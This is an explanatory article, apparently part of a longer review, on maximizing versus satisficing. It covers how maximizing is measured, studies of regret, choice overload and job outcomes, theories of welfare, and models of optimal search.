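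Earlier studies had found correlations of only 0.40 to 0.63 between difficulty and indecisiveness. Cheek and Goebel blame these low figures on the two difficulty items in the short form of the original scale, one of which is about renting videos. Their data support this, since the two items correlated at 0.57 with indecisiveness, or about 0.82 after the usual correction for their poor reliability. So the original items seem to measure much the same trait as the newer scale, but less reliably.

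In *Vulnerable maximizers*, Kim and Miller (2017) had already found that difficulty accounts for one of maximizers' apparent weaknesses. In their first study, 99 people imagined buying a wireless computer mouse, chose one of six equally attractive models and rated how much they liked it. They then read a bad review of it and rated it again. The average rating fell from 7.6 to 6.2 on a nine-point scale.

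People who scored higher on the Maximization Scale lowered their ratings slightly more, but the correlation (0.17) was not significant by the usual standard. The drop in ratings correlated 0.25 with the scale's difficulty items, 0.11 with its search items and 0.02 with its high-standards items. People with high standards still liked their mouse more than others did after reading the review (a correlation of 0.21).

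Kim and Miller's third study followed Cheek and Schwartz's model and measured difficulty in choosing separately from maximizing. Difficulty predicted how far people's ratings of a product fell after a bad review, but neither the goal nor the strategy of maximizing reliably did. Ratings fell by 2.65 points among people who reported more difficulty and by 1.34 among the rest. The purchases were imaginary, and rating a product lower after a bad review is not quite the same as regret. Still, people who struggled to choose seem to have reacted more strongly to the review, whether or not they wanted the best.

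### Is the link with regret partly circular?

Critics of the Maximization Scale think its difficulty items distort its relationship with well-being. Indecisive people tend to be more anxious, depressed and regretful, so a scale that counts indecisiveness as maximizing will make maximizers look worse off. Similarly, if a questionnaire measuring how much people run included questions about sore knees, high scorers would have more knee trouble than low scorers, but this would be poor evidence that running hurts the knees.

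How circular this makes the finding depends on the scale. Turner's difficulty scale includes "I often experience buyer's remorse" and an item about wanting to change one's mind after deciding. These items come close to measuring regret itself, which helps explain the scale's correlation of 0.80 with regret. The original difficulty items are about gifts, clothes, videos and letters, and don't mention regret. Their correlation of about 0.4 with regret is therefore a real finding, though it is about indecisive people.

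Turner's satisficing scale has the same fault in reverse. It had a correlation of 0.44 with happiness and none with regret, but Cheek and Schwartz point out that items such as "Good things can happen even when things don't go right at first" have more to do with making the best of things than with stopping at a good enough option. The scale also had a correlation of only 0.12 with the Maximization Scale. If it did measure satisficing, it would be a serious mistake to call low scorers on the Maximization Scale satisficers, as researchers usually do.

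Wanting the best has almost no correlation with difficulty in choosing, so difficulty does not seem to be a typical symptom of that goal. Schwartz and colleagues included it in their scale because they expected people who want the best to find choosing harder, which is reasonable with thousands of products on sale. There is a case for including a typical symptom in a scale meant to identify people who suffer, but researchers cannot then use that scale to show that maximizing causes the symptom.

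### What remains when difficulty is removed

Cheek and Goebel's second study allows a rough estimate of the cost of maximizing as the two-component model defines it. The goal had a correlation of −0.04 with regret, search had one of 0.23, and the two had a correlation of 0.45 with each other. If each person's scores for goal and search are added with equal weight, the correlation of the sum with regret is:

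(−0.04 + 0.23) / √(2 + 2 × 0.45) ≈ 0.11

In the same 279 people, scores on the original Maximization Scale correlated with regret at 0.51. Most of the correlation therefore disappears when the definition of maximizing changes.

The small remainder combines two opposite tendencies. A regression like the one for happiness and regret can separate them. Among people who want the best equally strongly, those who search more are more prone to regret:

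(0.23 − 0.45 × −0.04) / (1 − 0.45²) ≈ 0.31

Among people who search equally hard, those with a stronger desire for the best are slightly less prone to regret (coefficient −0.18). Cheek and Goebel likewise associate regret with the strategy of searching, and not necessarily with the goal of getting the best. They cite Cheek and Ward's *When choice is a double-edged sword* (2019), among other research, in support.

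Some of the regret that goes with searching may still come from indecisiveness. Holding difficulty constant reduces the link between search and regret from 0.23 to about 0.10. If people keep searching because they cannot make up their minds, the lower figure is closer to the effect of searching itself. If searching makes the choice hard, the higher figure is fairer, because the difficulty is then a result of searching. Ana's week of reviews would have been a burden either way, and it would be odd to ignore the strain of choosing among 30 phones just because it is not part of the definition of a maximizer.

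Researchers can use experiments to make people maximize and see what happens. Cheek and Schwartz describe a series of such experiments in Ma and Roese's *The maximizing mind-set* (2014), which used tasks to put people in a frame of mind to compare options and get the best. These people felt more regret and less satisfaction afterwards, and were more likely to return or exchange what they had chosen. Ma and Roese did not define maximizing to include difficulty, so their result is not circular. It suggests that comparing options to get the best can itself produce regret, at least for a while, even in people who do not usually maximize.

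## Do extra options hurt maximizers more than satisficers?

Extra options may hurt maximizers slightly more than satisficers, but the case for this is weak. In an experiment with 611 online shoppers, a longer list of products did practically no more harm to maximizers than to satisficers, and much of the evidence for a difference is indirect.

The question is whether adding options changes maximizers' satisfaction by a different amount than satisficers'. Maximizers are less happy on average, but that does not answer the question, because the gap in satisfaction could be the same however many options a shop stocks.

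Even if the changes differ, that is not always a reason to offer people different option sets. It would be with these invented ratings of satisfaction, from 1 to 7:

| | 6 chocolates | 30 chocolates |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficers | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Maximizers | 5.5 | 5.0 |

In this example, the shop should show satisficers all 30 chocolates and maximizers only six. If the satisficers' rating with 30 chocolates were instead 5.3, extra options would still hurt maximizers more (by 0.5 points, compared with 0.2). But everyone would be better off with six, so the shop would not need to know who was a maximizer. Tailoring the options to each person makes sense only if the same options help some people and hurt others.

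Extra options sometimes leave people less satisfied or less willing to choose at all, an effect psychologists call choice overload. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) found an average effect of about zero across 63 results and no condition that was sure to produce overload. *Too Many Doors, and Too Few* (Cai and Mo, 2026) summarises a later synthesis of 99 results, which found that overload is most likely when the options are complex, the task is difficult, and people have no clear preferences or goal.

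### Maximizers go out of their way for more options

Maximizers do not seem to expect large option sets to be bad for them. Luan, Liu and Li (2022), in *Taking Decisions Too Seriously*, asked 175 Americans to imagine buying a sweater. They could walk five minutes to a store with eight sweaters or drive 40 minutes to a mall with 40. On a scale from 0 (strongly preferring the nearby store) to 100 (strongly preferring the mall), maximizers averaged 71 and satisficers 53.

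Luan and colleagues think this is because maximizers take the same decision more seriously. When 202 other people rated the importance of buying 11 products, maximizers gave higher ratings even to dish soap (56 out of 100, compared with 41) and pens (49, compared with 34). In the sweater study, maximizing no longer clearly predicted a preference for the mall once the researchers accounted for importance.

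Distance may also deter maximizers less than satisficers. In a later study with sweaters, satisficers' preference for the larger store rose from 51 to 73 when the researchers left out the travel times, while maximizers' preference rose only from 79 to 86. But with smartphones, both groups' preferences rose by about five points. All these trips were imaginary, and the studies measured how much people want a large option set, which may differ from how much it benefits them.

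Dar-Nimrod, Rawn and colleagues (2009), in *The Maximization Paradox*, found that maximizers were more willing than satisficers to give up time and other resources for a larger option set. In two of the studies, maximizers who had made this sacrifice were less satisfied with their choice than maximizers who had chosen from a small set, and less satisfied than satisficers.

Cheek and Schwartz cite this as evidence that a preference for large option sets can undermine satisfaction. But people had to give up time to get the larger set. They may have expected more of it as a result, or resented the lost time, and so could have been disappointed even if the extra options did no harm in themselves. The maximizers who most want a large set may also be the hardest to please. A cleaner test would assign the larger set at random, without requiring anyone to give up time for it.

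### Experiments with music, chocolate and soda

In *What Moderates the Too-Much-Choice Effect?*, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2009) had 80 students in Berlin and 87 in Bloomington, Indiana, choose a classical CD twice, once from a set of six and once from a set of 30. After each choice, the students heard two minutes of the CD and rated their satisfaction and regret. At the end, they said how much they would pay for each CD. Since everyone chose from both sets, the researchers could calculate an overload score for each student, which was higher the better the small set had done compared with the large one.

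Students' overload scores were almost unrelated to their scores on the Maximization Scale. The absolute correlation was 0.13 in Berlin and 0.02 in Bloomington, neither reliably different from zero. Proneness to regret did not predict overload either. The researchers also asked students how hard they had tried to pick the best CD from each set. Only one of the four resulting correlations with overload was notable (0.34, for the small set in Bloomington).

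On all three measures, 46 of the students did better with six CDs and 58 did better with 30. Maximizing did not explain which students were in which group, and Scheibehenne and colleagues point out that these differences between students may be due to chance.

This design suits the question well, but it could easily have missed a small difference. With 167 students, a correlation above about 0.25 is unlikely, but one of 0.1 is quite possible. Each overload score is also based on only two choices, so a student who happened to dislike one recording might look overloaded, or the opposite. Students also looked up only about 15 of the 30 CDs on average and took around a minute to choose.

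Moser, Phelan and colleagues (2017), in *No Such Thing as Too Much Chocolate*, suspected that picking a CD to hear for two minutes had not brought out people's tendency to maximize. They built a realistic online shop and randomly assigned 611 people to choose from 12, 24, 40, 50, 60 or 72 chocolate bars. Each person had a one in ten chance of receiving the bar they picked. Participants filled in the Maximization Scale before choosing and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7 afterward.

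Satisfaction averaged 6.1 and hardly depended on the number of bars. Maximizers were a little less satisfied whatever the number. To see whether extra bars hurt them more, compare a fairly typical maximizer, one standard deviation above the average score, with a satisficer one standard deviation below it. They are 23 points apart on the total score, which runs from 13 to 91. The estimated interaction is −0.00003 for each extra bar and each point on the scale, so going from 12 bars to 72 would lower the maximizer's satisfaction, relative to the satisficer's, by:

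0.00003 × 60 × 23 ≈ 0.04 points

The researchers' 95% credible interval runs from about 0.4 points worse for the maximizer to 0.3 points better. If their model is right, the true value has a 95% chance of lying in this range. They had started by assuming that the extra 60 bars would lower the most extreme maximizer's score by over three points more than the most extreme satisficer's, but the data outweighed that assumption.

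Moser and colleagues provide the best evidence against an interaction, at least for cheap goods. But their smallest set had 12 chocolate bars, so they would have missed any harm that sets in between six and 12 options. They also asked about satisfaction before anyone had tasted the chocolate or learned whether they had won it, which left little time for regret.

A few smaller or less direct experiments fill in the picture:

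- **Soda.** Moser and colleagues describe an experiment by Arunachalam and colleagues (2009) in which maximizers put a higher dollar value on a soda they had chosen from six than on one they had chosen from 24. Moser and colleagues take this as a sign that maximizers react worse to large sets.
- **Search results.** Oulasvirta, Hukkinen and Schwartz (2009), in *When More Is Less*, gave 24 people 30 seconds to pick the best search result. They were more satisfied when choosing from six results than from 24. But according to Moser and colleagues, nobody in the group scored high on maximizing, so the experiment cannot tell us how maximizers differ.
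- **Mental effort.** In two experiments, Musial and Kienzler (2025), in *How Maximizing and Satisficing Mindsets Impact Choice Overload*, measured how much mental effort choosing took, using questionnaires and, in the second experiment, the size of people's pupils. Larger sets took more effort, but the evidence that a maximizing mindset made any difference to this was weak.

Long lists might also hurt maximizers because maximizers find them harder to cut down. In *Maximizers and Satisficers*, Khare, Chowdhury and Morgan (2021) studied the tendency to choose few options but also reject few, which leaves many undecided. Maximizers showed this tendency more strongly than satisficers when they had a lot of information. Satisficers showed it more strongly when they were in a good mood or thought about how things could have turned out worse. Large sets could plausibly wear maximizers down in this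 way, but the study was about how people sort options, and having more information is not quite the same as having more options.

### Choosing a career

A wide choice may trouble people more when they are choosing a career than when they are choosing a chocolate bar. Cai and Mo surveyed 1,036 young adults in six Chinese cities who were deciding on a career direction. The participants filled in three questionnaires, four weeks apart, between March and May 2026. In the first, they reported how many kinds of work they thought were realistically open to them and answered items from Turner and colleagues' alternative search scale about how thoroughly they searched before choosing. In the second, they reported how much they expected to regret their career decision, and in the third, how much difficulty they were having in making it.

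Cai and Mo predicted that decision difficulty would follow a U-shaped curve, with more options making the decision easier for people who have few and harder for people who already have many. They expected difficulty to start rising at a smaller number of options for maximizers, because people who compare every option with every other have more to regret giving up.

The curve did turn. If *B* is the breadth of a person's options, in standard deviations from the average, the part of their difficulty that depended on breadth was:

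−0.117*B* + 0.089*B*²

This is lowest where *B* = 0.117 / (2 × 0.089) ≈ 0.66, and 27% of participants were above that point. In a parallel analysis of how many occupations people were seriously considering, the lowest point was about 6.5, while the median participant was considering five.

The evidence for the fall in difficulty is much stronger than the evidence for the rise. The slope was reliably positive only among the 62 people with the widest range of options. The bend was no longer reliable when the researchers left out the 2.5% of participants at each end. People considering seven or more occupations did not report more difficulty than those considering six or fewer.

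Maximizing did strengthen the link between options and regret. At average breadth, one standard deviation more options went with 0.16 standard deviations more anticipated regret among low maximizers and 0.31 among high maximizers (people one standard deviation below and above the average for maximizing). In Cai and Mo's model, this moves the turning point from 1.00 for low maximizers to 0.47 for high maximizers. Adding up their estimates gives the change in difficulty, in standard deviations, that goes with one standard deviation more options:

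| Options the person already has | Low maximizers | High maximizers |
|---|---|---|
| Few (*B* = −1) | −0.28 | −0.29 |
| Average (*B* = 0) | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| Many (*B* = 1) | 0.00 | +0.11 |

When there are few options, having more is associated with an easier decision for low and high maximizers, to the same degree. Once there are many, further options are associated with slightly more difficulty for high maximizers and no change for low maximizers. Between the two groups' turning points, more options are associated with an easier decision for low maximizers but a harder one for high maximizers, which would justify tailoring the number of options to the person.

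But the estimates are too uncertain to act on. The 95% interval for the turning point runs from 0.46 to 3.17 for low maximizers and from 0.14 to 1.11 for high maximizers, so the two overlap a good deal. The shift also depends on Cai and Mo's assumption that maximizing can change the link between options and regret, but not the remaining link between options and difficulty. If maximizers benefit more than others from a wide choice in some other way, perhaps because they make better use of it, the turning points could be closer together or even in the reverse order.

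No one assigned the participants their options, either. Cai and Mo acknowledge that people who are struggling to decide may report many options because they have not ruled any out. They recommend experiments that give people different numbers of career options.

### How strong is the case?

In *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice*, Misuraca, Nixon and colleagues (2024) treat it as easy to see that overload is a bigger problem for maximizers. Their argument is much the same as that of Schwartz and colleagues (2002). They also cite a study of job-seeking students, but that study compared maximizers with satisficers without varying the number of jobs available. The argument is reasonable, but the predicted difference did not appear in the experiments with CDs and chocolate, where it should have applied.

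One possible reason is that the Maximization Scale combines components with opposite effects. In five studies with 1,479 people, Cheek and Ward's *When Choice Is A Double-Edged Sword* (2019) found that the maximization goal was associated with positive experiences of choice and alternative search with negative ones. If wanting the best makes a large set more welcome and searching through it makes it more tiring, the two effects could cancel out in a total score. Cai and Mo measured only search, which may be why they found a difference.

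General scores may also be a poor guide to how someone approaches a particular choice. Zhu, Wang and Xie (2022), in *Maximize when valuable*, asked 315 students how much they maximized in six areas of life. Maximizing in studying correlated only 0.18 with maximizing in food and 0.25 with maximizing in clothing. People tended to maximize more in the areas they valued more. A student who agonises over courses may therefore be relaxed about chocolate, but an experiment that sorts people by their general score would still count her as a maximizer.

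Finally, the difference may be small. In the career study, the interaction between options and maximizing explained 0.9% of the variance in anticipated regret. An experiment would need roughly 870 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, more than either Scheibehenne's or Moser's group had. So small an effect probably would not make a general maximizing score useful for deciding how many options to show someone. How thoroughly the person searches in the area concerned might be a better guide, but researchers would first have to show that this predicts who is better off with fewer options.

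## Do maximizers get better results, and are they better off?

Maximizers seem to do better than satisficers on some outcomes, such as starting salaries, and worse on others. It is harder to say whether they are better off overall, because a maximizer may get a better job but like it less. The answer then depends on what well-being is and on whether maximizing caused either the better job or the dissatisfaction.

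### The graduates who earned more and felt worse

Most claims that maximizers get better results go back to one study of job-hunting students, *Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz, 2006). In November 2001, 548 students who were starting to look for work answered an online survey that careers offices at 11 American colleges and universities had directed them to. About 70% answered a second survey in February, when they were applying and going to interviews, and 56% answered a third in May, when they were accepting offers.

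The students rated 11 of the 13 items on the Maximization Scale. The researchers classified students who scored above the median as maximizers and those who scored below it as satisficers.

| | Maximizers | Satisficers |
|---|---|---|
| Applications planned (median) | 20 | 10 |
| Average starting salary | $44,515 | $37,085 |
| Satisfaction with accepted job (1 to 9) | 7.02 | 7.58 |
| Bad mood in November (1 to 9) | 5.54 | 4.81 |
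| Bad mood in February | 5.40 | 4.81 |
| Bad mood in May | 4.50 | 3.91 |

The row on applications excludes students at the 15 top-ranked universities, where both groups typically planned 30 applications. The satisfaction score combines students' satisfaction with the offer and their confidence that they had chosen well. The mood score covers feelings about the job search, such as stress and worry, and, in May, feelings about the coming job among students who had accepted an offer.

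Maximizers earned $7,430 (20%) more than satisficers, but the two groups overlapped a good deal. If salaries followed a bell curve, a random maximizer would have earned more than a random satisficer about 65% of the time. The satisficer would have been more satisfied with their job about 59% of the time. Maximizers still rated their jobs 7 out of 9 on average, so they weren't unhappy with them.

The 20% is also a raw difference. Iyengar and colleagues controlled for sex, age, university rank, field of study and grades in a separate calculation, in which each extra point on the nine-point maximizing scale went with $2,630 more in salary. Their other figures imply that the average maximizer scored about 1.65 points above the average satisficer, so the adjusted gap is roughly:

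$2,630 × 1.65 ≈ $4,300

That is about 12% of a satisficer's salary. The analysis covers only about 120 students, and the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted gap runs from about $1,300 to $7,400.

Among students with the same salary, maximizers were still less satisfied. An extra $10,000 in salary was associated with only about 0.14 points more satisfaction, which is not reliably different from zero.

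### Where the pay and the dissatisfaction came from

Iyengar and colleagues looked for factors that might explain both results. Maximizers relied more on outside influences, namely careers services, rankings of top companies, family advice and comparisons with other students. This accounted for some of their higher pay, reducing the coefficient for maximizing from 0.20 to 0.15. The number of interviews and offers did not, because maximizers received about as many of each as satisficers.

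Daydreaming about very different jobs and wishing one had pursued more options partly explained the link between maximizing and lower satisfaction. Controlling for both weakened the link from −0.28 to −0.14. But a student who wishes she had pursued more options is already expressing some dissatisfaction, so these two factors explain less than they appear to.

Maximizers were already in a worse mood than satisficers in November, and the gap shrank slightly over the later months of the search, from 0.73 points to 0.59 in May. They may have been gloomier people to begin with. However, the two mediators still predicted lower satisfaction after the researchers controlled for mood in November. This check is reasonable but imperfect, because the mood question was about the job search, not how students generally felt.

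### What else could explain the salaries

Differences in field of study don't explain the salary difference very well. Maximizing was unrelated to field or grades, and the salary analysis controlled for both. But the controls were coarse, so two economics graduates counted as alike even if one joined a bank and the other a charity. The researchers also did not adjust salaries for the cost of living.

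Ambition is harder to rule out as an explanation. A student who cares a lot about money will look for well-paid work, and may also agree that she never settles for second best. Her higher pay would then come from what she wanted in a job rather than how she searched for it. Ability could also matter, since grades are a poor measure of how well someone interviews.

Maximizers might also have bargained harder, which would explain how they got more money from the same number of offers. Iyengar and colleagues did not measure this, but maximizers did bargain harder in one version of the ultimatum game described earlier. Negotiating does seem to raise pay. *Pushing the Envelope* (Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia, 2025) reports two field experiments with over 3,100 job seekers in the American technology sector, in which light encouragement to negotiate led more people to try it and raised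 their pay.

Maximizers do not always explore more before they choose. In a conference poster, *Maximizing Tendency in Adolescence Relates to Higher Career Choice Anxiety*, Kenner and Sage (2023) reported that maximizing adolescents were more anxious about choosing a career and more decided about it, but had spent less time exploring careers.

The job study's results are harder to interpret because its total score combines wanting the best with finding choices difficult. Wanting the best might explain the higher salaries, and difficulty choosing might explain the bad moods. If so, the students who earned more and the students who felt worse were to some extent different people.

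Misuraca and colleagues were still citing the job study in 2024 as evidence that maximizers make objectively better decisions. About 120 salaries from one spring are not much support for such a general claim, especially since the study did not assess the jobs' working conditions, colleagues or chances of promotion.

### More good outcomes and more bad ones

Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2007) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Maximizers versus satisficers*, which studied an older and more varied group. They analysed answers from 360 people aged 18 to 88 in the Pittsburgh area. Nearly half were recruited through social service organisations in poorer parts of the city.

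Participants went through a list of 41 unwelcome events that might follow from poor decisions, from ruining clothes in the wash to losing a home to foreclosure or spending a night in jail. Rarer events counted for more because they are probably more serious. For most events, people got credit for avoiding them only if they had been in a position to experience them. Someone who had never had a driving licence, for example, got no credit for not losing one.

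People who scored higher on the Maximization Scale reported worse outcomes, with a coefficient of −0.26. Controlling for other decision-making styles, age, sex, education, social position and skill at decision tasks halved the coefficient to −0.13, though it remained statistically significant. Parker and colleagues describe the link as largely unaffected by the controls, which understates the change.

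People who want the best, or say so on a questionnaire, are evidently not always good at finding it. The maximizers in Pittsburgh were more likely to put decisions off (*r* = 0.37), to rely on other people (0.29) and to decide on the spur of the moment (0.31), which the researchers had not expected. Parker and colleagues suggest that people who keep postponing a decision may end up making it in a rush. Maximizers also did slightly worse on tasks that test skills such as ignoring money already spent and judging how much one knows.

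As in the job study, the direction of causation is uncertain. People who have been through a foreclosure or a divorce may resolve to choose more carefully, and so become maximizers. Parker and colleagues think this is especially plausible for poorer people, who face greater risks with fewer resources.

The two studies do not strictly contradict each other, because one measured salaries and the other used a list of 41 misfortunes, which leaves out good outcomes such as a good job or a happy marriage. The same people could have higher salaries and more misfortunes. Polman (2010), in *Why Are Maximizers Less Happy than Satisficers?*, proposed this explanation and found that maximizers get more good outcomes and also more bad ones.

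Cheek and Schwartz illustrate the idea with job applications, which bring both offers and rejections. Suppose one application in ten succeeds. A satisficer who applies for ten jobs can expect one offer and nine rejections, and a maximizer who applies for 20 can expect two offers and 18 rejections. If an offer feels as good as six rejections feel bad, the satisficer's total is 6 − 9 = −3 and the maximizer's is 12 − 18 = −6. The maximizer has two jobs to choose from but feels worse. If an offer felt as good as ten rejections feel bad, the totals would be +1 and +2, and the maximizer would feel better. The explanation therefore works only if the bad outcomes outweigh the good ones overall. They may, since people tend to feel losses and setbacks more keenly than gains.

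This account only partly fits the graduates. Maximizers planned more applications but did not receive more offers, so if they carried out their plans, they mostly received more rejections. Those rejections could help explain their moods but not their pay. The evidence on happiness is also indirect. The World Database of Happiness lists Polman's paper but excludes it from its collected findings on the grounds that it used no valid measure of happiness.

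### Money and meaning

More recent work suggests that maximizers may manage money well. Silber, Hoffmann and Belli (2024), in *When “good enough” is not good enough*, found that maximizers had higher financial well-being, whether maximizing was defined as high standards or as alternative search. Maximizers also reported more self-control with money, which seemed to account for at least part of the difference. Search usually goes with regret but did no harm here, perhaps because comparing options is more worthwhile for mortgages than for sweaters.

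Silber's (2025) doctoral thesis, *How and Why a Maximizing Decision-Making Style Affects Individuals’ Financial Well-Being*, reports the two studies, a survey of 324 people and an experiment with 150. In the experiment, the researchers put people into a maximizing frame of mind and again found higher financial well-being. This is better evidence of cause than a survey, but a short exercise can change only how people see their finances and what they choose to do next, not what they have saved or owe.

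The evidence on meaning in life is more consistent, though most of it comes from East Asia. In China, Ma and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between maximizing and meaning in life. The link was still about 0.37 after they controlled for positive feelings and other differences, so it did not merely reflect a cheerful mood. Maximizers' tendency to plan for the future accounted for nearly a third of the link.

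Shim and colleagues measured how much unmarried South Koreans felt their lives had meaning and, separately, how much they were looking for it. People who searched harder for the right career tended to look harder for meaning (*r* = 0.45) and to feel they had more of it (0.38). Looking for meaning and having it were closely related (0.68). Among people looking equally hard for meaning, the correlation between searching for a career and having meaning falls to about 0.11. So people who search hard for a career do seem to find their lives more meaningful, but mostly because they also tend to look for meaning, whether they already did or began to while searching.

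Ma and colleagues suggest that someone who has put great effort into a choice and feels bad about it may come to see the effort as meaningful in order to justify it.

### One graduate under four theories

Suppose Ana, one of the maximizing graduates, takes a job at $44,500 and rates her satisfaction at 7 out of 9. Had she accepted the first decent offer, she would have earned $37,000 and rated her satisfaction at 7.6. This assumes that maximizing caused both differences, which the job study could not establish. Still, it is right to compare Ana with herself making a different choice, because comparing her with Ben would bring in every other difference between them.

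**Hedonism** counts how pleasant her life is. Ana spent months feeling more stressed and expects to enjoy her job less, so on the evidence available in May she is worse off. But hedonism counts her whole life, and the students had not yet started work. If her mood during the search was 0.6 points worse for six months, and the cost ended there, a small improvement over the next ten years would make up for it:

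0.6 × 6 / 120 = 0.03 points

An extra $7,500 a year might buy that much pleasure. But if her dissatisfaction lasts as long as the job does, the salary probably won't make up for it, because pay was only weakly related to satisfaction among the graduates. Some evidence suggests that such feelings do last. *Choosing to be happy?* reports that in a large national sample, people who maximized less had better day-to-day well-being two years later, even after the researchers controlled for demographic differences and bad life events.

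According to **life-satisfaction theory**, Ana's welfare depends on how she judges her life as a whole. Her job is only one part of her life, so a gap of 0.6 points in job satisfaction might barely lower that judgment. Maximizers tend to be less satisfied with their lives, and if Ana holds her life to the standard she applies to jobs, she is worse off here too. But she might be proud of never having settled, in which case the search that spoiled her mood could raise her opinion of her life.

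On an **objective list** account, the answer depends on what the list includes. Money is usually left off because it is valuable for what it can buy. Margolis, Schwitzgebel and colleagues drew a similar distinction in their questionnaires about the goods people believe they have attained. One scale includes good relationships and intellectual or artistic achievement, and draws on philosophical ideas of flourishing. Another includes attractiveness and power, and is based on research into the possibly excessive allure of money, image and power. Ana's salary would not raise her score on the first scale unless the better-paid job also allowed her to achieve more.

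If autonomy is on the list, her search may have both helped and harmed her. She learned more about her options, which should make her choice better informed. But she also relied more on rankings and on what her classmates were doing, and may have ended up with the job other people would most admire. If a meaningful life is on the list, the findings on meaning could count in her favour. But they show only that maximizers feel their lives are meaningful, and most objective-list theorists would want to know whether those lives really are.

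Under **desire theory**, the result is mixed. Ana wanted a good job and has one. She probably also wanted more money, as most people do. *Choosing money over meaningful work* (2024) found that people preferred higher pay to more meaningful work in their current jobs. But she also wanted the best job. If 200 jobs would have suited her and she applied for 20 at random, there was only a one in ten chance that the best one was among them, and she would still have had to get it. So that desire is probably unfulfilled. If she happens to have the best job, the desire is fulfilled under desire theory, even though she will never find out.

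How much Ana's unfulfilled desire matters depends on how the theory counts desires. Ben wanted a good job and got one, while Ana got a good job but also wanted the best one. If only fulfilled desires count, they are equally well off. If frustrated desires count against a person, Ana is worse off, only because she wanted something more. This is awkward because it implies that people can improve their lives by wanting less. Versions of the theory that count only well-informed desires partly avoid this problem. If Ana knew what finding the best job would take, she might want only the best job she could find with a reasonable search, and she may well have that already.

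### Is her dissatisfaction a mistake?

One could argue that Ana is wrong to be dissatisfied. She has a better-paid job than she would otherwise have had, and she may be comparing it with jobs that do not exist. Iyengar and colleagues suggest that maximizers overestimate how good the best outcome will make them feel and underestimate how much they will suffer in pursuing it. On this view, her rating of 7 reflects her habit of comparing far more than the quality of her job.

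A hedonist can grant all of this and still hold that Ana's dissatisfaction makes her worse off, because worry based on a false belief is just as unpleasant as worry based on a true one. A life-satisfaction theorist would reply instead that Ana is judging her situation by her own standards, rather than reporting a fact about the labour market that she could get wrong, and that nobody else is in a position to say those standards are too high.

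Ana's critics could reply that some judgments do depend on facts. If she rates her job a 7 because she wrongly thinks a perfect one was available, she might revise the rating once she learned the truth. But the same argument applies to satisficers. Ben may be content only because he doesn't know about a better job he could have had, and if ignorance discredits Ana's rating, it discredits his too.

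It is also possible that Ana is right about the job. Parker and colleagues point out that maximizers may concentrate on salary because it is easy to compare, and neglect other things that make work satisfying. Her job might pay more but have worse hours or duller colleagues. Researchers could test this by comparing maximizers and satisficers who do the same work for the same employer. If the maximizers were still less satisfied, the job would not be the reason.

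Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate the judgment from the feeling. Ana's belief that she could have done better may be false, and if so it is poor evidence about her job. But the hours she spends regretting her choice make her life worse whether or not the belief is true.

### Where the theories agree

All four theories can imply that Ana would be better off with the same job and less regret. She would feel better, probably judge her life more favourably, and have something she presumably wants. Most objective lists include pleasure or freedom from suffering. The exception would be regret that did some good, for instance by teaching her to choose better next time.

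The theories also all imply that an unpleasant search that achieves nothing doesn't make a person better off. If Ana spends another month on applications, dislikes it and ends up with the same offer, the effort doesn't improve her welfare unless she values the effort itself or learns something from it.

The Pittsburgh outcomes are similarly easy to judge. Foreclosure and a night in jail are painful, unwanted and bad for almost anything that might be on an objective list. If maximizing leads to more of them, maximizers are worse off in that respect whichever theory of welfare is right. The theories disagree only about cases like the graduates', where a person seems to gain something real and feel worse for it.

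## Is settling for good enough rational?

Settling for good enough is rational when the likely improvement from looking further isn't worth the extra time, effort or money. It can also be rational when nobody can work out how much better the result of looking further would be. Turning down a better option that is already on offer and takes no extra time, effort or money is harder to justify, though the philosopher Michael Slote thinks even that can be reasonable.

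### When every look has a price

Suppose each phone in a very large shop would be worth between 0 and 1 to Ben, with every value equally likely. Examining a phone takes time and trouble, which leaves him worse off by *c* on the same scale. The best phone he has found so far is worth *t*.

The next phone will beat it with probability 1 − *t*. If it does, it will be better by (1 − *t*)/2 on average, because the better phones are spread evenly between *t* and 1. The expected gain from one more look is therefore:

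(1 − *t*) × (1 − *t*)/2 = (1 − *t*)²/2

Ben should keep looking while this is more than *c*. His acceptance threshold is the value at which the two are equal:

(1 − *t*)²/2 = *c*, so *t* = 1 − √(2*c*)

If each look costs 0.02, the threshold is 0.8. One phone in five reaches it, so Ben examines five on average. The phone he buys is worth 0.90 on average and the search costs him 0.10, which leaves 0.80.

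Ana examines 20 phones and buys the best, which is worth about 0.95 on average. Subtracting 0.40 for the search leaves her with 0.55, so she has a better phone than Ben but is worse off. If she had to fix the number in advance, she would do best to examine six, which would leave her with 0.74. That is still less than Ben's 0.80, because she would keep looking even if the first phone were excellent and stop after six even if all of them were poor.

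On this account, satisficing is optimizing that takes into account the time, effort and money that searching takes. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) point out in *Satisficing* that Simon himself worked out such an optimal threshold for a house seller in the appendix to his 1955 paper. Economists have since derived similar rules for many kinds of search. Even a person who will be happy only with the best option may need a threshold. If options come in random order and she cannot go back to one she has passed up, she is most likely to get the best one by passing up the first 37% and then taking the first that beats them all.

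The right threshold depends on how burdensome each person finds looking, so the calculation does not favour satisficers as a type of person. If the burden of each look is only 0.0002, the threshold rises to 0.98 and the search takes about 50 looks. Anyone who can search with little effort, perhaps because software does the work, should be fussier. If Ana enjoys comparing phones, she may as well see them all.

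### When nobody knows the odds

Ben could calculate his threshold only because he knew how the phones' values were spread and what each look cost. Simon thought people rarely know such things. His house seller would need almost complete information about the odds of every later offer. Ben could do some research first, but research takes time, and so does deciding how much to do. If he tried to optimize every such decision, he would always have another one to make first and could never start.

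This argument is at the centre of Simon's idea of bounded rationality, the rationality available to someone with limited information and limited powers of calculation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the term now covers models of effective behaviour that weaken or reject the ideal conditions assumed for economic man. Artinger and colleagues separate the situations in which those conditions hold from those in which they fail:

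- **Risk.** The chooser knows all the options, everything that could happen and the probabilities. Roulette is an example.
- **Intractability.** The problem is well defined, but nobody can compute the best answer. Chess is an example.
- **Uncertainty.** Nobody can list everything that might happen, let alone attach probabilities to it. This is the usual situation of someone choosing a career.

They accept the optimal strategy as the standard under risk. When a problem is intractable or uncertain, nobody can find that strategy, so it makes sense to compare strategies that people can use.

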